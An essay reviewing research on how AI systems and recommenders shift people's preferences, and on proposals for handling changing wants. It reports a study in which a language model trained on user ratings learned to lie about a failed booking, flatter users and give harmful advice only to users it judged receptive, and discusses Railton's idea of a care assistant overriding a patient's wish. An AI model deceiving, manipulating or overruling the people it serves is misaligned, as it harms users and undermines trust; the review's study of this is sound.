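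Several researchers have trained systems on simulated users to test whether the systems learn to influence people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned to recommend media in ways that changed simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and three co-authors, describes a way to reduce such changes. Before a recommender was deployed, they estimated how it would shift users' preferences, and they penalised it for departing from the shifts they had defined as safe. The penalised systems produced shifts that were significantly closer to the safe ones. Carroll and his co-authors note that there is no ground truth for human preferences, so with real users they could check only whether their model predicted behaviour.

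Researchers can observe preferences directly in these simulations only because programmers decided what the users want, how their wants change and how long the changes last. The results show that ordinary algorithms will exploit changeable preferences if they find them, but not how changeable real people's desires are.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did something similar with language models. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users whom other language models simulated. The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to:

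- encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent;
- claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed;
- leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking;
- agree with users' political views, however extreme.

In a further test, which used therapy-like conversations, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and gave them harmful advice, while behaving well with everyone else. Adding safety examples did little to stop this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

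Williams and colleagues trained the model to look only one or two steps ahead, so their experiment supports the claim that a short horizon doesn't remove incentives to influence users. It doesn't show a system changing anyone's desires. The users who wanted drugs already wanted them before the conversation began, and the model learned to approve. The smoking advice came closer to changing desires, since those users were undecided and the model made them more likely to go ahead. But the model changed only simulated choices, by withholding evidence, and there was no real person in whom a change could last.

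### Evidence from real people

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring desires. The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

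Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately, as Berridge did with rats. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference tended to widen over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

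If satisfaction is the standard, a desire shouldn't grow while its object becomes less satisfying. This would make the change more like the smoker's craving than the lawyer's disappointment. But the evidence isn't that clear, because people still found the relationship-seeking versions somewhat more engaging at the end, so they had some reason to want them more. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also an indirect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The effect built up over a month of regular use, but a new standing desire would have to persist after the conversations stopped.

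Most research on persuasion doesn't measure whether people's intrinsic desires change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises recent experiments, including one in which AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In another large set of experiments, persuasion depended mainly on how many facts a model gave, rather than on its size or on tailoring messages to the individual. Findings on tailoring are mixed, and one study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. If these systems persuade mainly by giving facts, they may be changing what people believe about the options without changing their intrinsic desires.

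*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human by text, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

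The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of *accurate* claims. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. They therefore changed their attitudes in response to what looked like evidence, whether or not it was good. The new attitudes need not reflect new desires, either. A woman who is persuaded that a tax would pay for hospitals may support it because she has wanted good hospitals for years.

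The fourth study measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. People may have given more because they now thought a small gift would do more good, without caring more about children than before.

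Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. For people in the first three studies, this was five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the donation study a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after that study. They did not detect larger donations from people who had talked to the AI than from people who had talked to a fundraiser or about something else.

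One conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect. But the incentive to influence people doesn't depend on lasting effects. Bob goes back to normal as soon as the system leaves him alone, but the system still has an incentive to convert him because it can show him another conspiracy theory at the next step. Many people talk to the same AI system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects.

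## What rules for updating preferences have been proposed?

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared mostly differ in whose scores the system should maximise. Other proposals address the more practical question of what the system should do when someone's wants change. For the man who ordered steak for three years and then lentils for a fortnight, a rule should specify what to order tonight and whether the system may encourage, question or obstruct the change.

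### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A follower of Hume could agree, since Fred's only mistake is a false belief about the boxes.

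Yudkowsky's full proposal goes much further. He wants a future superintelligent AI to act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. Its designers would have to give it a "dynamic", a procedure for working this out from knowledge of people's minds. Three quantities affect how far the AI should trust the result:

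- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, but he might find a distant wish incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.

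Under Yudkowsky's proposal, if there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

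By analogy, a system should order lentils if the man would still want them after learning more about his health and the advertisements he has seen. But Yudkowsky warns people against using his idea too freely on one another. He says a helpful friend should stop extrapolating once the other person would no longer readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He thinks a superintelligent AI needs different precautions.

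The proposal faces the earlier objections to full-information theories, including that what people end up wanting may depend on how they learn the facts. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem with the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what AI Fred would want someone to build. Fred would need years of education to answer, and the different people he could become would probably give different answers.

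If what Fred values is a latent target, some of these future Freds have made mistakes or still have more to learn. If there is no target, they may all be equally well informed, and the AI needs a reason to follow one rather than another. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act only where the extrapolations converge and otherwise leave people's options open. This is cautious, but whether the extrapolations converge depends partly on which paths the designers include. He excludes the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, and he expects the extrapolation to leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television. These choices are sensible, but they already favour some ways of changing over others.

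Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes decide what the extrapolation includes. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Someone could instead extrapolate a Fred who keeps his hatred and loses his scruples, and this Fred might be embarrassed that he ever hesitated. Fred's wish to be a better person is a good reason to extrapolate the Fred without hatred instead. But if he had no such wish, or wished to be more ruthless, the method would need a standard that didn't come from his wishes.

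### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that it is unclear how an AI would carry out Yudkowsky's extrapolation. They propose instead asking people what they care about and recording the answers in a form anyone can inspect.

One proposal defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to them as more than a means to something else. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open matters only as a means, while whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects something the person values.

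In their study, each participant went through four steps:

1. They picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they gave a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.
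3. The chatbot turned their answers into a "values card", with a title and a list of things to attend to.
4. They read three stories by GPT-4 in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether this person had become wiser.

One participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. Her card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users act on their religious beliefs, and she accepted it only for conversations with fellow Christians.

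Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value "wiser" than an old one, in a given context, if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one. This may be because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with other concerns. For example, a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity may realise that he always wanted his son to feel a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to give him that. If he moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family life, he has started to care about something else, which they call a "shift in focus". They want to record only steps of the first kind, so their distinction is close to the one between learning and mere change.

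A step becomes a link in the moral graph when a majority agrees that it is a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues then rank the values with PageRank, a formula designed for web pages. In a simplified version, each value starts with one point and adds its total to the score of the value that people judge wiser. Suppose people judge curiosity wiser than three other values, play wiser than two others, and wonder wiser than curiosity. Curiosity then gets 1 + 3 = 4 points, play gets 1 + 2 = 3, and wonder gets 1 + 4 = 5. Wonder ranks first, although people directly judged it wiser than only one other value. A value that few people thought of can therefore reach the top, but one mistaken judgement near the top can also decide the result.

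A chatbot could then work out which context applies at each point in a conversation and answer by the highest-ranked value for that context.

The study involved 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each typically took about 15 minutes, and together they produced a graph with 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. These results show that people liked the process, but Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested a chatbot trained on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether one would treat anyone better.

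The researchers also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of the conversations. As more judgements came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ordering, but it fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value and one question. Facing this decision may have changed what these participants valued as well as informing them.

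### Does agreement on what is wiser show learning?

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small loop in the graph. If people's judgements were arbitrary, we might expect more loops, in which, for example, people judged one value wiser than a second, the second wiser than a third, and the third wiser than the first. But it takes 84 links to join 85 values without a loop, so if most of the values are connected, few of the 100 links are left to form one. A consistent ranking could also come from shared taste, as when a family agrees that cheesecake is better than trifle and trifle better than jelly.

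The stories are a bigger problem. GPT-4 wrote them to make each step look like a plausible gain in wisdom, but it could as easily tell the homework story in reverse. In that version, a father who has always encouraged his son's curiosity notices that the boy drops every hobby when it gets difficult. He realises that he wanted his son to feel a sense of achievement, and that this takes discipline. If participants approved of this story too, their approval would be better evidence of how persuasive the writing is than of which value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing each version to half the participants would help to measure this effect.

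Suppose participants reliably prefer one direction. If the parent wanted a sense of achievement for his son all along, his change can pass the working test, because his opinion doesn't determine whether curiosity or discipline produces that sense of achievement. But a follower of Hume will say that he only learned about means. If the old value had no deeper purpose for the new one to clarify, agreement shows only that other people share the new value, not that it is correct. The agreement might also reflect a shared culture. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their method works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates, and similar results there would be better evidence of learning.

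Even a reliable graph wouldn't settle the dinner order, because most changes of taste don't make anyone wiser or less wise. An assistant could still use the graph to decide what to consider when someone asks for advice about food.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a way to avoid judging every change in preferences. They think satisfying preferences can't be the aim of a general-purpose assistant, because preferences shift over time and between contexts. The assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job should meet criteria for that job. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, and nobody would need to combine everyone's preferences into one ranking.

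We already treat many human roles this way. A pharmacist who gets a new prescription checks the dose and warns about side effects, but she doesn't ask whether the customer's desire for treatment has become more accurate. Similarly, people might agree that a dinner-ordering system must follow the latest clear request, ask when it is unsure, and never promote a dish because it is more profitable. The system would then order lentils whether the man had learned something, changed his taste or was in a passing mood. If this was a mistake, he could ask for steak the next day.

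The method is harder to apply to Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asked for fast food. If the latest request always won, her first request would be useless, but if earlier commitments always won, hers would bind her even if she had since learned that her diet was making her ill. The people who set the standard still have to decide which changes can cancel a commitment, but they can do so openly and in advance. They may also be able to agree on a procedure without agreeing on when a change in desire counts as learning. For example, they could require the assistant to wait a day before dropping a commitment. Someone who thinks Alice has learned something and someone who thinks she has given in to temptation could both accept this.

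The main weakness is that stakeholders' agreement depends on what they want at the time. Stakeholders may agree to a bad standard if recommendation systems have already changed their wants, or if a company has more bargaining power than its users. Standards will also need revising, which raises the question of when a change to a standard is an improvement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim that their arguments are decisive.

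### Rules about how people change

A role's standards could include limits on how a system influences people. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues that AI designers need to avoid the risk that a system causes illegitimate changes in people's values and the risk that it prevents legitimate ones. Under her criterion of self-determination, a system that changed people's values the way the cult made Elsa love jazz would be causing illegitimate change.

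The second risk is less obvious, because the system doesn't have to manipulate anyone. Suppose the man who disliked free jazz had used a music service that played only what he already enjoyed. He might never have heard the music he came to love. He would have been like the players in the fruit game who never tried the fruits they underestimated, except that the service would have made the choice for him. Ammann connects this risk with "value collapse", in which people turn what they value into an explicit measure and then stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A reader who sets out to finish 50 books a year may stop choosing long novels, and a system that helps her reach her target will make this worse.

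Preventing such a change may be wrong, not just a missed opportunity. Ammann compares it to living in a society that arbitrarily stops people from pursuing new aspirations, which would restrict their freedom even if they were content. Someone might object that people don't want to lose the values they care about most. Parfit's young socialist, for example, would have welcomed a system that kept him loyal to his ideals. But he would have asked for that protection, while the jazz listener never asked the service to preserve his taste.

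Reducing one of the two risks can also increase the other. A service that recommends free jazz to people who dislike it lowers the second risk but may raise the first. Ammann's criterion favours a service that lets users see why it recommends something and turn the recommendations off, but it doesn't determine how many unfamiliar songs the service should play.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also focus on how preferences develop. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The man who switched to lentils might still crave steak but have a new goal of lowering his cholesterol, or he might have started to think of himself as a vegetarian. A system that records only his orders would miss the difference, and might suggest steak when his resolve is weak.

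Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem, like keeping a room's temperature within a range while the weather changes. They want to govern how a system affects the way people's preferences develop over time. This development should be coherent, be something the person endorses on reflection, rest on good information, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and leave the person able to act when the future is uncertain. The woman's craving for the watch fails the information condition, even if she endorses the craving. This condition is close to the working test's requirement of a response to evidence.

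The conditions can conflict, though. The torturer's new pity for his victims makes his preferences less coherent, but most people would want a system to leave it alone. To apply the framework, designers would have to measure each condition and decide which matters most.

Kanwal and Tran themselves describe a further difficulty with measurement. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. So a system that asks people whether they endorse a change may affect the answer by how it asks. Kanwal and Tran conclude that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. If so, no such system can follow a rule never to influence anyone. Their framework can still help designers compare kinds of influence, but it is not an experiment and doesn't show that a system built this way would protect people.

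### Machines that take part in moral learning

Peter Railton suggests that machines, which have so far followed rules supplied by people, could also help people improve their values. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he argues that designers can't simply give machines our value system, because people don't share one. He also rejects using the public's average opinion. Average moral opinion was very different two or three hundred years ago, and we think it has improved in some ways since. A machine that had adopted the average opinion of that time would have had no way to correct it.

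Railton takes the way children learn as his model. If a substitute teacher tells a class of three- or four-year-olds to raise their hands before speaking, they do. If she tells them to jab the child next to them with a pencil, they refuse and say it would hurt the other child. Nobody rewards them for refusing. Railton thinks children learn this distinction largely through experience, without much explicit instruction. Even infants keep track of which adults are helpful, including to other people. He expects that machines working with people could learn to notice harm, fairness and trustworthiness in a similar way.

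Railton describes a system that looks after an elderly person and detects a problem with a vital sign. The person tells it not to inform the doctor. Railton wants the system to consider whether keeping quiet would be in the person's best interests, rather than simply adopt the preference, and to learn from its mistakes. Such a system would treat a new want as Railton does, as something that might be right or wrong about what is good for the person.

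The obvious danger is that a machine could learn the wrong thing and then overrule people. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how to balance this danger against the possible benefits, Railton replied, "Wish I had an answer". He added that machines with no moral judgement of their own would serve malicious people. That is a good argument for building machines that can refuse to do harm, but a weaker one for letting them act against the wishes of the people they look after, since the children in his example refuse to hurt someone without taking over the class.

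Railton's proposal also needs a way to tell whether a machine that disagrees with us has discovered something or gone wrong. He suggests starting from practices of moral criticism that already help people solve problems, such as treating similar cases alike and giving weight to everyone's interests. These practices could show that a machine favoured its owner. They would be less useful for judging whether a patient's wish for privacy matters more than her health, since impartial people disagree about that.

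### What developers have published

Companies already have to decide how their assistants should treat people whose wants change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models behave. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Like Ammann's, this rule is about process. It clearly applies to someone who uses a model to run a manipulation campaign. If an assistant soothes Alice's worries about fast food because its training rewarded satisfied users, the rule taken by itself applies less clearly, since nobody set out to manipulate her.

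OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarifies how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and adds a section on being clear about what a model can and can't do. The guidance on teenagers may be relevant to changes in what people want, because Kirk and colleagues found that adults who used warmer, relationship-seeking models became more inclined to seek AI companionship.

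Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. By good values it means real care and ethical motivation together with practical wisdom, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It still sees a place for firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, or where flexibility would give someone a reason to manipulate the model.

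This approach is closer to Railton's than to a fixed list. A model with good judgement could treat Alice's second request differently depending on whether she had new information or was just tired. But it would have to detect the difference, and the models that Li and colleagues tested often failed to detect that a preference had changed at all. Strict rules would be easier for outsiders to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement sacrifices some predictability and transparency.

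In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany complains that Anthropic explains little about how it uses the constitution in Claude's training. He also thinks the constitution avoids some hard questions, such as what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with helping to build an information environment that people can trust. A similar conflict could arise over changing what users want, if they would be better off wanting to use Claude less.

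It is hard to tell from these documents how the models behave. In its announcement, *Claude's New Constitution* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI present tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which they call a "north star" that the company keeps working towards. Such tests can catch a model that flatters or deceives someone in a conversation. But to find out whether an assistant gradually changes what its users want, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.
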